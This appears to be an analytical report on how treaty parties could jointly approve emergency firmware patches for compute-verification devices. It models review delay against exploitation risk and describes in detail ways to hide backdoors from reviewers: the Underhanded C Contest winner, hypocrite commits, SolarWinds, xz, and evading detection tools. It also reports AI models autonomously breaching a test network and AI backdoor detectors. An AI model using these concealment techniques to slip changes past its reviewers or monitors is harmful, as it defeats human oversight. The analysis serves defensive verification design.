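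Microsoft then stopped giving several Chinese companies proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. A spokesperson said the limits applied to partners in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to their governments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, took this as apparent confirmation that Beijing was passing MAPP information to its hackers. Microsoft did not confirm this and declined to give the status of its investigation, and Beijing denied involvement in the attacks. The new rule depends on a country's laws, so Microsoft could have adopted it as a precaution without identifying a leaker. The timing is suspicious, but nobody has publicly shown that a partner leaked the flaw.

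Whether or not there was a leak, states in a treaty would have fewer ways than Microsoft to deal with the risk. Microsoft can withhold the demonstration code or drop a partner, and a MAPP partner can't hold up the patch. A state that must approve a patch has to see the change before it signs, the other states can't easily expel it, and it can exploit the flaw while its own review delays the patch. Excluding suspect parties also has drawbacks. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese cybersecurity, told The Wire China that having Chinese partners in MAPP was still good because it let the United States see more of what China could do.

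The SharePoint case also shows that the danger can outlast the patch. Microsoft issued further updates in July for related flaws, including one that let attackers bypass a protection. The attackers had also stolen cryptographic keys from some servers, so Microsoft told customers to replace their keys after patching. If a flaw in a treaty device exposed the private key that signs its reports, a cheating host could keep forging reports after installing the fix, so the parties would have to replace that key too.

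### Laws that require early reporting

Some governments require companies to tell them about flaws within a day or two. China's 2021 rules give vendors two days to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. *China sets new rules*, from the law firm Garrigues, describes the suppliers' duties as meant to ensure timely fixes and guidance for users. Suppliers must also immediately alert the maker of any faulty component.

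Critics object that the reports also reach China's hackers. Research by Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, found that the Ministry of State Security can access any flaw that companies report. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US congressional commission USCC, goes further and says that the ministry exploits these flaws. Microsoft reported that Chinese groups used more zero-days soon after the rule took effect. This fits the critics' account, although an increase alone can't show where the groups got the flaws.

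Companies have reason to take the reporting duty seriously. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) recounts that a Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company hadn't promptly reported the Log4j flaw. The legal basis for the suspension is unclear.

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In August 2025 a Chinese association backed by the country's internet regulator said that US actors had used a flaw in Microsoft's email software to steal military data, according to Bloomberg's *China Says US Exploited Old Microsoft Flaw for Cyberattacks* (2025). Defenders of the reporting rule can fairly say that China isn't the only state that keeps flaws for its own use, but compulsory reporting also gives a state the flaws that private researchers find, a broader source than its own agencies' discoveries.

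Industry has a separate complaint about fixed deadlines. An earlier Chinese draft would have given companies 90 days to develop a remedy and 10 days to patch services. DigitalEurope (2019), a trade association, replied that such limits could make fixes less effective and less stable, and that fixing hardware flaws often requires several parties to coordinate. Jointly approved firmware would need even more coordination.

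The Cyber Resilience Act has a shorter deadline but covers fewer flaws. Manufacturers must send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Under the Act, these duties apply from September 11, 2026.

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter that many government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or hackers could steal. The main reply is that the duty covers only flaws already under attack, so at least one attacker knows about them. The notices describe the problem in general terms, and the response team can delay passing them on for good security reasons. These limits lower the risk but don't remove it, since a flaw that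 one group is exploiting may still be unknown to every other government.

These laws could conflict with a treaty's own procedure. Suppose a Chinese data-centre company finds a flaw in its guarantee processors. It may have to report the flaw to its government within two days, and according to Recorded Future, the same rules prohibit disclosure to foreign entities. Unless the treaty made an exception, China would know about the flaw before the other states that must approve the patch.

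### How quickly can attackers act?

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, measures how long attackers take to exploit a flaw, counting from the release of the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean at −7 days, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available.

The mean of −7 days can hide a lot of variation. It would be the same if attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch and two others four and five days after theirs. The figure also can't include flaws that nobody exploited, so it doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a newly discovered flaw. But it does suggest that when attackers want a flaw badly enough, they often have it before defenders start rushing to fix it.

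Mandiant's figures come from its investigations of real break-ins, and Kutscher says that espionage groups target devices such as routers and the gateways that let staff connect from outside. Attackers anywhere in the world can probe many of these over the internet. A guarantee processor deep inside a data centre is much harder for an outsider to reach, so the average may exaggerate the risk from foreign spies. It could also understate the risk of cheating by the host, which can send messages to its own devices whenever it likes and wouldn't call in investigators afterwards.

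Kutscher also reports that the median espionage case in 2025 went undetected for 122 days, a figure that includes cases involving North Korean IT workers. Routers and similar equipment have little storage and often leave investigators with few traces. Treaty devices might well have the same weakness.

#### What AI changes

AI is making attacks faster and cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network so far in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had strong security controls, and its designers hadn't planted a way in.

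*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At these prices, any approver could afford hundreds of attempts during a ten-day review.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. States with their own models wouldn't face those safeguards either. A company network also gives an attacker many more openings than a small, single-purpose processor, so the result can't show how long a model would need to break treaty firmware. In the tests on real systems covered in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6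 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evidence from actual attacks is less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI tools also help defenders. The NCSC's chief said developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

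Treaty firmware would be far smaller than Linux, but its approvers may still have to review urgent patches often. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC wanted IT teams to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). States that review each other's code line by line are unlikely to approve patches that quickly.

### What a few extra days could cost

A simple calculation shows how the threshold affects the risk. Suppose five approvers review a patch independently, and each takes 10 days on average. Suppose also that their review times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are fairly quick but a few take much longer. An approver that hasn't signed after 10 days will still need another 10 on average.

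With five reviews under way, the first signature arrives after an average of 10 ÷ 5 = 2 days. Four reviews remain, so the next signature takes another 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 days. The gaps before the third, fourth and fifth signatures average 3.3, 5 and 10 days. The expected wait is therefore 7.8 days for three signatures, 12.8 for four and 22.8 for all five, including 10 days for the last approver alone.

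Now suppose that, as long as nobody has exploited the flaw, the risk that someone will do so is a constant 5% per day. When m reviews remain, the next signature comes before an attack with probability m ÷ (m + 0.5). Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of reaching the threshold safely. For all five signatures:

5/5.5 × 4/4.5 × 3/3.5 × 2/2.5 × 1/1.5 ≈ 0.37

The chance of exploitation before approval is then about 63%. It falls to 45% with a threshold of four, and to 31% with a threshold of three.

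These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has the data to set them for a real treaty device. The result depends heavily on the daily risk. At 1% a day, the chances are about 20%, 12% and 7% for thresholds of five, four and three. At 10% a day, they are 83%, 67% and 50%. Review could raise the daily risk, because more people learn about the flaw.

The assumption that approvers act independently is also doubtful. Allies may share experts or wait for each other's verdict, and a hostile approver may refuse to sign. The table shows how different behavior by the approvers would change the average wait and the chance of exploitation during it, assuming a 5% risk each day.

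| How the approvers behave | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five review independently | 22.8 days, 63% | 12.8 days, 45% | 7.8 days, 31% |
| All five sign at the same moment, after 10 days on average | 10 days, 33% | 10 days, 33% | 10 days, 33% |
| Two pairs of allies each sign together, and the fifth approver signs alone | 18.3 days, 54% | 15 days, 47% | 8.3 days, 31% |
| One approver never signs, and the others review independently | No approval | 20.8 days, 59% | 10.8 days, 39% |

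If all five approvers sign together, requiring fewer signatures saves no time. If four of them are two pairs of allies, requiring four signatures instead of five saves only about three days, because both pairs must still sign. The number of signatures required matters most when one approver refuses. If three are enough, the patch then takes only three days longer on average than if all five were cooperating.

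The calculation also treats attack and delay as independent, which they may not be. If B is stalling because its hosts are already using the flaw, the chance of exploitation is 100% from the start, and each extra day gives those hosts more uncounted computation. But the figures also leave out a benefit of waiting, which is the chance that another reviewer catches something hidden in the patch.

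## How could a patch hide an unwanted change?

To hide an unwanted change in its fix, A would have to write code that looks right to experts from B and C and misbehaves only when A wants it to. Ideally for A, the change would also look like an honest mistake if anyone found it. There is no record of anyone trying this on an AI treaty device, so the evidence comes from open-source software, commercial products and a programming contest about nuclear inspections.

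### A contest to fool weapons inspectors

The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write C code that looks innocent but secretly does something else. C is common in firmware. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the 2015 contest and helped design the task.

In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to disarm, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains fissile material before its owner destroys it. A detector measures the warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, a count of the rays at each energy level. The spectrum would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the inspectors never see it. Instead, a program compares it with a reference and shows them only "yes" or "no". Treaty inspectors who receive a flexHEG certificate that reads only "less than X operations" are in much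 the same position, because they have to trust the code behind a very short answer.

Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest wrote the function that compares the two spectra. It had to reject fakes reliably but accept them under unusual conditions that the host could arrange. The judges gave more points for short, readable code and for flaws that the entrant could pass off as mistakes (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*).

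The contest drew over 40 entries, and about a third used the same trick. When a program computes something undefined, such as zero divided by zero, the result is a value called "not a number", or NaN. Any test of whether a NaN is smaller than another number is false. If the program reports a fake when the score is below the threshold and a match otherwise, a NaN score therefore counts as a match. Most of these entries did poorly, because C programmers are wary of any division without a check for zero. Philipp Klenze wrote a better one, which calculated the probability of each count in a way that broke down when a count approached 2,000. A host could cause this by packing the fake with a short-lived radioactive material.

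Craver calls Klenze's flaw data-triggered because the object in front of the detector sets it off. Other entries had environment-triggered flaws, which depend on the state of the computer. Stephen Oman's program accepted fakes if the clock went backwards during the scan, and Ghislain Lemaur's did so if someone had changed the owner of a log file. The judges tended to prefer data triggers because these need no extra assumptions, but inspection experts told them that environmental tampering was hard to rule out when the host has physical custody of the machines.

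The malformed message in the opening case is a data trigger. The host of a treaty device also controls its power supply, its temperature and the timing of its network traffic, and could use any of these to trigger a flaw. Reviewers who test a patch only by sending messages to the device will miss such a flaw.

#### How the winning entry worked

Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. His program smooths the two spectra, checks that the total radiation isn't suspiciously low, and compares the peaks by a standard method. The flaw is that two of the files disagree about the size of a number:

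1. C programmers put shared definitions in header files, which other files can include. Åkesson's header defines a type of number called `float_t` as 8 bytes long. A standard system header also defines `float_t`, usually as 4 bytes.
2. The file with the main function includes Åkesson's header. The file that compares the spectra includes only the system header. The compiler processes the two files separately, so it never sees both definitions together.
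3. If the main function passes on 1,000 numbers of 8 bytes each, the comparison function reads 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each. It stops halfway through the spectrum and ignores the rest.
4. The comparison function also takes each 8-byte number for two 4-byte ones. The counts are whole numbers below a million, which leave the back half of the 8 bytes filled with zeros. Every second value is therefore zero in both spectra and matches perfectly.
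5. The front half comes out distorted. An 8-byte number has an 11-bit exponent, which sets its rough size, while a 4-byte number has only 8 bits for this. Losing three bits has roughly the effect of taking the eighth root, so a peak 100 times as high as another looks less than twice as high.

The program's result depends on the positions of the peaks in the first half of the spectrum and hardly at all on their heights. A host could remove most of the fissile material and keep the total radiation looking normal by adding another radioactive substance whose peaks fall in the half that the program ignores.

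Åkesson tested the idea on 1,000 invented materials. For each, he made a forgery with 10% of the real material and 90% of something else. Many of the forgeries failed, but Åkesson points out that a host can pick the best one. The trick doesn't work on 32-bit x86 Linux, where `float_t` has a different size, so reviewers who tested the code there would miss it.

At the time, no standards existed for writing or reviewing arms-control verification code, according to NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. The contest can't show how often reviewers would miss such a flaw, because the judges knew that every entry had one. Entrants also wrote whole programs, while A would have to fit its change into firmware that B and C had already read.

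### A few lines can be enough

Adding to existing code can make a flaw easier to hide. Many vulnerabilities need several conditions at once, and a large program may already meet all but one of them. A patch that supplies the last condition can look harmless by itself.

Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, give an example from the Linux kernel that was apparently an honest mistake. A programmer added one line to a function's error-handling code so that the kernel would release an object it no longer needed. But the code that called the function also released the object. The kernel could then use memory it had already given up, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control of a machine. The added line followed a common pattern and seemed to fix a real bug, and the flaw stayed in the kernel for five years.

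Wu and Lu, at the University of Minnesota, wanted to know whether someone could deliberately hide a vulnerability in a patch. They wrote tools that searched the Linux kernel for places where one more condition would create a vulnerability, and found 921 candidates of one type and 4,657 of another. They read 100 of each and chose three. For each, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that fixed a small problem but also added the missing condition. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". One researcher did all this within a week.

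In August 2020, researchers emailed deliberately flawed patches to Linux developers under false names. They planned to wait until a maintainer approved a patch, then reveal the flaw and supply a correct fix, so that no bad code would reach users.

The outcome of the experiment is disputed. Wu and Lu presented it as proof that the method was practical. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quoting the Linux news site LWN, reports that two fake accounts sent five patches, three of which had real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of the three, though not always because they had noticed the bug. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that the Linux Foundation's advisory board concluded the review process had worked because developers caught or ignored every incorrect patch. But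 ignoring a bad patch isn't the same as detecting it, and three patches are too few to establish whether the method is practical.

Wu and Lu's figures on past mistakes are more useful. They collected flaws of the same type from 2015 to 2020 and compared the number that maintainers had blocked in review with the number that had got through. Maintainers had caught 56.6% in the baseline group, but only 42% of flaws in error-handling code, which seldom runs, and 19.4% of flaws that depend on two parts of the program running at the same time. The true rates are lower because these figures leave out flaws that are still undiscovered.

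A's fix for the malformed message would probably be in error-handling code too. Treaty reviewers would have advantages over Linux volunteers, since they would expect sabotage and have far less code to read than the kernel's 28 million lines. But A could spread a flaw over two versions, supplying all but one of the conditions for it in a routine update and the last one in an emergency patch months later. B's experts would catch this only if they read the patch together with the rest of the firmware.

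#### The ethical dispute

The study caused an outcry when it became widely known in April 2021. Wu and Lu argued that they had studied a process, not individual people, and their university's ethics board had agreed that this wasn't human research. Critics replied that the researchers had deceived volunteers and wasted their time without consent. One commenter under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) countered that an intelligence agency could have sent the same patches and would never have admitted it. The researchers withdrew the paper, and their department called the project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

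The clean-up took much more work than the experiment. Developers re-examined 435 earlier contributions from the university. They couldn't remove them all, because many had fixed real bugs. If the parties to a treaty caught A planting a flaw, they would face the same task, since every earlier patch from A would become suspect.

States could run tests like Wu and Lu's without the ethical problem by consenting in advance. A neutral body could occasionally send the approvers a patch with a planted flaw, signed with a test key that no real device accepts. The treaty parties could then measure how often their own reviewers catch such flaws.

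### Attacks that bypass the reviewers

An attacker can also leave the source code alone and tamper with a later step, such as compilation. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders broke into the company's build system and added a backdoor to its network-management software while it was compiling. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers as an ordinary update. Its engineers would not have found the backdoor by reviewing their own source code.

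The attack on xz, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, combined several methods. Someone spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer and in 2024 released versions with a backdoor that weakened the security of remote logins. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. A script that assembled it was in the release package but not in the public repository, where most people would read the code. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) notes that the attackers also disabled an automated testing service that might have exposed them. An engineer discovered the backdoor because logins had become slightly slower.

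The treaty's approvers therefore have to agree on what counts as the source. Their experts should compile exactly the files they have read, including the build scripts and test data, and a small firmware project can remove most of those scripts and data. The xz case also shows the risk of relying on one respected expert, such as a neutral engineer from country C, however long that person has worked on the code.

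### Urgent fixes that fail honestly

Careful review also catches ordinary mistakes, which are common in rushed work. In December 2021, the developers of Log4j rushed out a fix for a flaw that let attackers run code on servers around the world. The fix was incomplete for some configurations. A second version followed within days, then a third to fix another problem. Under the assumptions of the earlier five-approver example, reviewing the three versions would have taken more than two months in total.

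Wu and Lu cite research on Linux and two other operating systems in which 39% of fixes for concurrency bugs were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect patches. B's experts may be similarly unfamiliar with code that A wrote, so they would do better to study the firmware before an emergency than to open it for the first time during one.

Honest errors are common, which also protects saboteurs. If B finds a flaw in A's patch, A can apologise and blame the rush, and B can't easily prove the flaw was deliberate.

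### What approvers can check

Approvers can carry out several checks during the review window. Some take hours and others could take weeks.

The quickest check is to rebuild the binary from the published source and compare hashes. If SolarWinds' customers had been able to do this, they would have seen that the update didn't come from the company's source code. But a reproducible build doesn't show that the source is harmless, so Åkesson's program would pass. The approvers also need the same compiler to get identical files, so a tampered compiler could give all of them the same bad binary.

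Next, they can compare the new binary with the old one to check that only the declared functions have changed. Existing tools list the functions that were added, deleted or modified. If A says it changed only the code that reads network messages, but the signing function is also on the list, A needs to explain why. The reason may be innocent, because compilers often rearrange code after a small edit. The comparison must also cover stored data, such as the table of approvers, which a patch can alter without changing any function. It can't reveal harm that arises in unchanged code, as in the Linux example, where a new line in one function combined with an old line elsewhere to create a flaw.

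The approvers then test the fix by sending the malformed message to a patched device. They can also run the old and new firmware side by side on millions of ordinary messages and check that the signed totals match. This would expose a crude undercount but miss a trigger that tests are very unlikely to hit by chance, such as a message containing one particular 16-byte value. Reviewers can partly make up for this by listing every line that no test reached and asking A to justify it, which is manageable for a patch of a few dozen lines.

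The strongest check is a mathematical proof that the patch changes nothing else. For the opening case, the approvers might want to prove two statements:

- For every well-formed message, the patched firmware produces the same total as the old firmware.
- For every malformed message, the patched firmware rejects the message and leaves the total unchanged.

A proof covers all possible messages, including those with a secret 16-byte value. A small program can check each step, so B doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Such proofs have traditionally required a lot of labour. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years. A treaty body could do most of this work before any emergency, and each patch would then require updating only the affected parts of the proof.

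Even so, a proof applies only to the properties someone wrote down and to a simplified model of the hardware. The two statements above don't cover what happens when the supply voltage drops, or whether the timing of the device's replies leaks a host's secrets. If the old firmware contains a hidden flaw, a new version proven to behave identically will have the same flaw.

### How much can automated tools find?

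Automated review could take over some of this work, and results from 2025 and 2026 are promising for simple backdoors. Kokkonis and colleagues built LILY, a tool that uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. LILY records which types of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm when an input leads to a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce for the same input.

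In ten-minute runs on 13 open-source programs, LILY caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single code changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. On clean code, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on single changes and 4.3% of runs on whole releases. It found every backdoor in at least one of 20 runs, so approvers could improve their chances by repeating the short test. In one case, LILY narrowed 1,407 changed lines down to seven suspicious ones.

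Treaty firmware would be a harder case for LILY. The backdoors in the study all needed the operating system's help, for example to run commands or read files. A device can drop part of a count without making any new request to the operating system, so LILY in its present form would probably miss the most obvious way to cheat. A version for treaty devices would have to monitor the signed totals instead. LILY is also limited by test coverage. In the code changes that Kokkonis and colleagues examined, tests reached only about 32% of the lines on average, mostly because the test set-ups were immature.

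AI models can look for suspicious code without triggering it. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, had a model summarise each function that differed between two binaries and score how sensitive the function's behaviour was. The model then judged whether the update as a whole was malicious. In tests with three kinds of malware and six open-source programs, the best version found 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The method also picked out the backdoor in xz, although that attack was famous and the model's training data may have included descriptions of it.

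The 98% figure would be much lower in practice, because three quarters of the updates in the test contained malware. If one update in a hundred were malicious, a tool that found 64% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 4% of clean ones would raise about six false alarms for every real one.

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a harder task. They had the compiled program and standard analysis tools, but no source code or older version to compare it with. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, and across all models, 28% of the checks on clean binaries produced false alarms. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 found code that would run any command an outsider sent, but dismissed it as a normal feature without checking where the command came from. In the later ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors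 in raw machine code?*, a GPT-5.2 model found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms.

Those models date from early 2026 or before, and much stronger ones have come out since. Treaty reviewers would also have the source code, the previous version and a short list of declared changes. Their detection rate for crude backdoors should therefore be well above 49%. But the people who planted these backdoors made little effort to hide them, and a state would try hard to hide its own. A could run its patch through every public tool and rewrite it until none flagged it. Approvers could respond by keeping some of their tools private.

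AI could probably cut the routine part of a review, including the rebuild, the comparison and a first search for suspicious code, to a day or less. It could also help experts write the proofs. But for a flaw as subtle as Åkesson's, there isn't yet enough evidence to let an AI's approval replace a reviewer's signature.

### What does a longer review buy?

Suppose the patch in the previous section's five-approver example contains a hidden change. We assume that each reviewer has a 0.6 probability of finding it, independently of the others, and refuses to sign if they do. The 0.6 figure is close to the 56.6% baseline that Wu and Lu found for honest mistakes in Linux.

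This example assumes that five reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of missing a hidden change, and that any reviewer who finds it refuses the patch. If all five must approve, the change passes only if all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If four approvals are enough, the change also passes when exactly one reviewer finds it, which raises the total to about 9%. If three are enough, it also passes when exactly two find it, and the total rises to 32%.

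The approvers are much more likely to catch an unwanted change if they share what they find. If nobody signs until three reviewers have finished, and all of them refuse when any one finds a problem, the change passes only if all three miss it. If each reviewer has an independent 40% chance of missing it, the probability that it passes is 0.4³, or about 6%.

These figures apply when all five approvers are looking for the flaw, as they would be if a rogue engineer had planted it. If one of the approvers planted it, that approver will sign anyway, leaving only four honest reviewers. The table shows both cases beside the risk from waiting, using the same 5% daily risk as before.

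| Rule | Average wait for a clean patch | Known flaw exploited during the wait | Hidden change passes, five honest reviewers | Hidden change passes, one approver planted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 22.8 days | 63% | 1% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 12.8 days | 45% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 of 5 | 7.8 days | 31% | 32% | 52% |
| 3 of 5, shared findings, three reviews before signing | 7.8 days | 31% | 6% | 16% |

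Sharing findings adds no time to the review of a clean patch. The 16% in the last column applies if the saboteur's review counts as one of the three. If the author's review doesn't count, the figure falls back to 6%, but the average wait rises to 10.8 days because three of the other four must finish.

Sharing lets one mistaken reviewer stop a good patch. If each reviewer wrongly flags a clean patch 5% of the time, the group of three will delay it 14% of the time, compared with 0.1% under an ordinary 3 of 5 rule and 23% under 5 of 5. A hostile approver could also invent a problem to cause delay. The approvers could require anyone who objects to supply evidence the others can check, such as a message that makes the patched device miscount.

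Independence among approvers matters even more for catching hidden changes than it did for delay. If all five approvers relied on the same AI model, and it found 60% of hidden changes, they would all miss the same 40%, however many approvals were required. Approvers should use different tools and divide up the work, with one state concentrating on timing, for instance, and another on the update code.

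The remaining choice is the length of the review window. Suppose three reviewers work in parallel for a fixed period and share their findings. Suppose also that each has a constant daily chance of finding the change, which gives each a 60% chance of finding it within ten days.

| Review window | Known flaw exploited | Hidden change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 22% | 25% |
| 10 days | 39% | 6% |
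| 20 days | 63% | 0.4% |

Extending the review from five days to ten raises the chance of exploitation by 17 percentage points and cuts the chance that a hidden change gets through by 19 points. But the reduction matters only if the patch contains a hidden change. If one patch in fifty does, the extra five days are worthwhile only if a hidden change would do at least about 46 times as much damage as the known flaw could do during the review. That ratio is plausible because a flaw that nobody notices for five years, like the one in Linux, stays open about 180 times as long as a ten-day review lasts.

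Nobody knows whether one patch in fifty is the right figure, and the review rules would affect it. If emergency patches get a shorter review than routine ones, a state that wants to hide a change has good reason to wait for an emergency, or to create one by reporting a flaw it has known about for years.

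## What happened when approval held up a needed change?

The delay figures in the earlier sections rest on assumed review times. In other fields, people have had to wait for approval before changing a shared system, and four of those cases are publicly documented in detail. One involves a blockchain lending service, another involves Georgia's voting machines, and two involve arms-control treaties. These cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often joint approval goes smoothly.

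### Compound's seven-day rule

Compound is a lending service that runs as code on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain together). No single person can edit the code. Holders of COMP, a token that Compound pays its users as a reward, vote on every change. Under the rules in Compound's documentation, a proposal goes through two days of review and three days of voting. If it wins a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour, it waits two more days in a "timelock" before anyone can put it into effect. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains the wait as a guard against someone rushing malicious code through.

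Proposal 62 was a routine improvement that let voters set separate rewards for lenders and borrowers and fixed some bugs. Its main developer, Tyler Loewen, wrote in *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes* that the new code had run on a test network for nearly a month. He credited several other people with finding bugs, writing tests or reviewing the work. Voters approved it 729,781 to 0, and it took effect on September 29, 2021.

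Within hours, Compound was paying some users far too much. Each of its lending markets keeps a running index of rewards, and each user's account stores the value of that index at the last payment. The user's next reward is the increase in the index since then, multiplied by the user's balance. Proposal 62 set the index in six markets to its standard starting value. Older code was supposed to give certain users the same starting value, but it did so only if the market's index was *above* that value. Because the two were now equal, the users' stored value stayed at zero, and the code paid them for a huge increase that had never happened. Fixing the bug required changing one condition. BlockSec's *The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) reports that one user received about 4,466 COMP, worth about $1.3 million, in a single transaction.

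#### Proposals 63 and 64

A developer known as Arr00 submitted Proposal 63 within hours of the discovery, to switch off reward payments until a proper fix was ready. It was in effect a restrictive measure, an emergency step that only switches something off, but it still had to go through the full seven-day approval process.

The proposal to turn off rewards would also make users' transactions fail at other financial services that had built products on Compound, because their code collected rewards automatically. Index Coop's *COMP-63 & COMP-64* records that its voting committee opposed the proposal by three to one, with one abstention. A member explained that nobody knew how far the damage to other services would spread, and that users had already taken most of the tokens.

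The proposal passed anyway, by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on October 6. By then Loewen had submitted Proposal 64, which corrected the faulty condition and let the other services keep working. Proposal 64 passed by 1,037,107 votes to 0 and took effect on October 8, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Blockworks gives the date as October 9.

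During the wait, another 202,472.5 COMP, then worth about $65 million to $69 million, moved from Compound's reserve into the flawed contract. Compound's team removed the claim function from its website, but users could still call the code directly. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP and left 130,000 unclaimed. They still held about 200,000, worth roughly $60 million, though nobody lost deposited funds.

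A small group called the "Pause Guardian" could stop new deposits, borrowing, transfers and forced sales of collateral in an emergency, but Compound's designers hadn't given it the power to stop reward payments. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) concludes that the group therefore lacked full crisis powers.

Fixed waiting periods caused the delay, so a lower vote threshold would have saved no time. Both emergency proposals received more than twice the votes they needed. In 2022, fewer than ten large voters decided about 70% of proposals, and they could probably have agreed within a day.

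To improve review, Compound's voters then hired the security company OpenZeppelin, chosen from three bidders, to audit the code and examine new proposals, according to *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023). In August 2022, an update to Compound's price data passed its audits but froze the market for Ether, Ethereum's own currency. The repair again had to go through the seven-day process, which OpenZeppelin said had "added a great deal of friction", according to Boardroom's *Compound Introduces an Improvement Proposal Process*.

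Compound's voters own the same token and mostly lose together when the code fails, whereas one party to a treaty may gain from a flaw. A public record also showed the exact size of Compound's loss, but if a host exploited a flaw to hide computation, the other treaty parties might never learn how much it had hidden.

### Georgia's voting machines

People who vote in person in Georgia use a touchscreen called the ImageCast X, made by Dominion Voting Systems. It prints a ballot with a QR code, and a separate scanner counts the votes in the code. In 2020 a federal court allowed experts for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the state to test one of the machines. J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on the work and filed their report under seal in July 2021.

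The worst flaw, as Halderman describes it, is much like the malformed message in the opening case. Before each election, county workers prepare a file that describes the ballot and copy it from a central computer to every touchscreen. An attacker who altered this file could install any code on the machines, so one break-in at a county office could affect polling places over a wide area.

Fixing the flaw took two decisions. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) tests and certifies voting systems, but each state decides whether to install an update. In a letter to Congress, the EAC (2024) explained that it has no authority to make states follow its standards and does not oversee machines already in use.

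| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert report to the start of federal testing | July 2021 to October 2022 | 15 months |
| Testing and certification of the update | October 2022 to March 2023 | 5 months |
| From certification to installation | March 2023 to at least October 2026 | More than 42 months |

The report was kept secret for part of the first stage, and Dominion received it only in December 2021, after the court told the parties to share it. In June 2022 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that confirmed nine flaws and urged officials to reduce the risks as soon as possible. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission offered to speed up its work on any patch in *EAC Issues Advisory on Dominion ImageCast X Component*.

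The update may have received less scrutiny than five months of testing suggests. The EAC had certified the flawed version in 2019, and it found that none of the nine flaws violated the standard it tests against. The EAC says the update addresses the flaws in the advisory, but Halderman and Springall couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the new software.

#### Why the state waited

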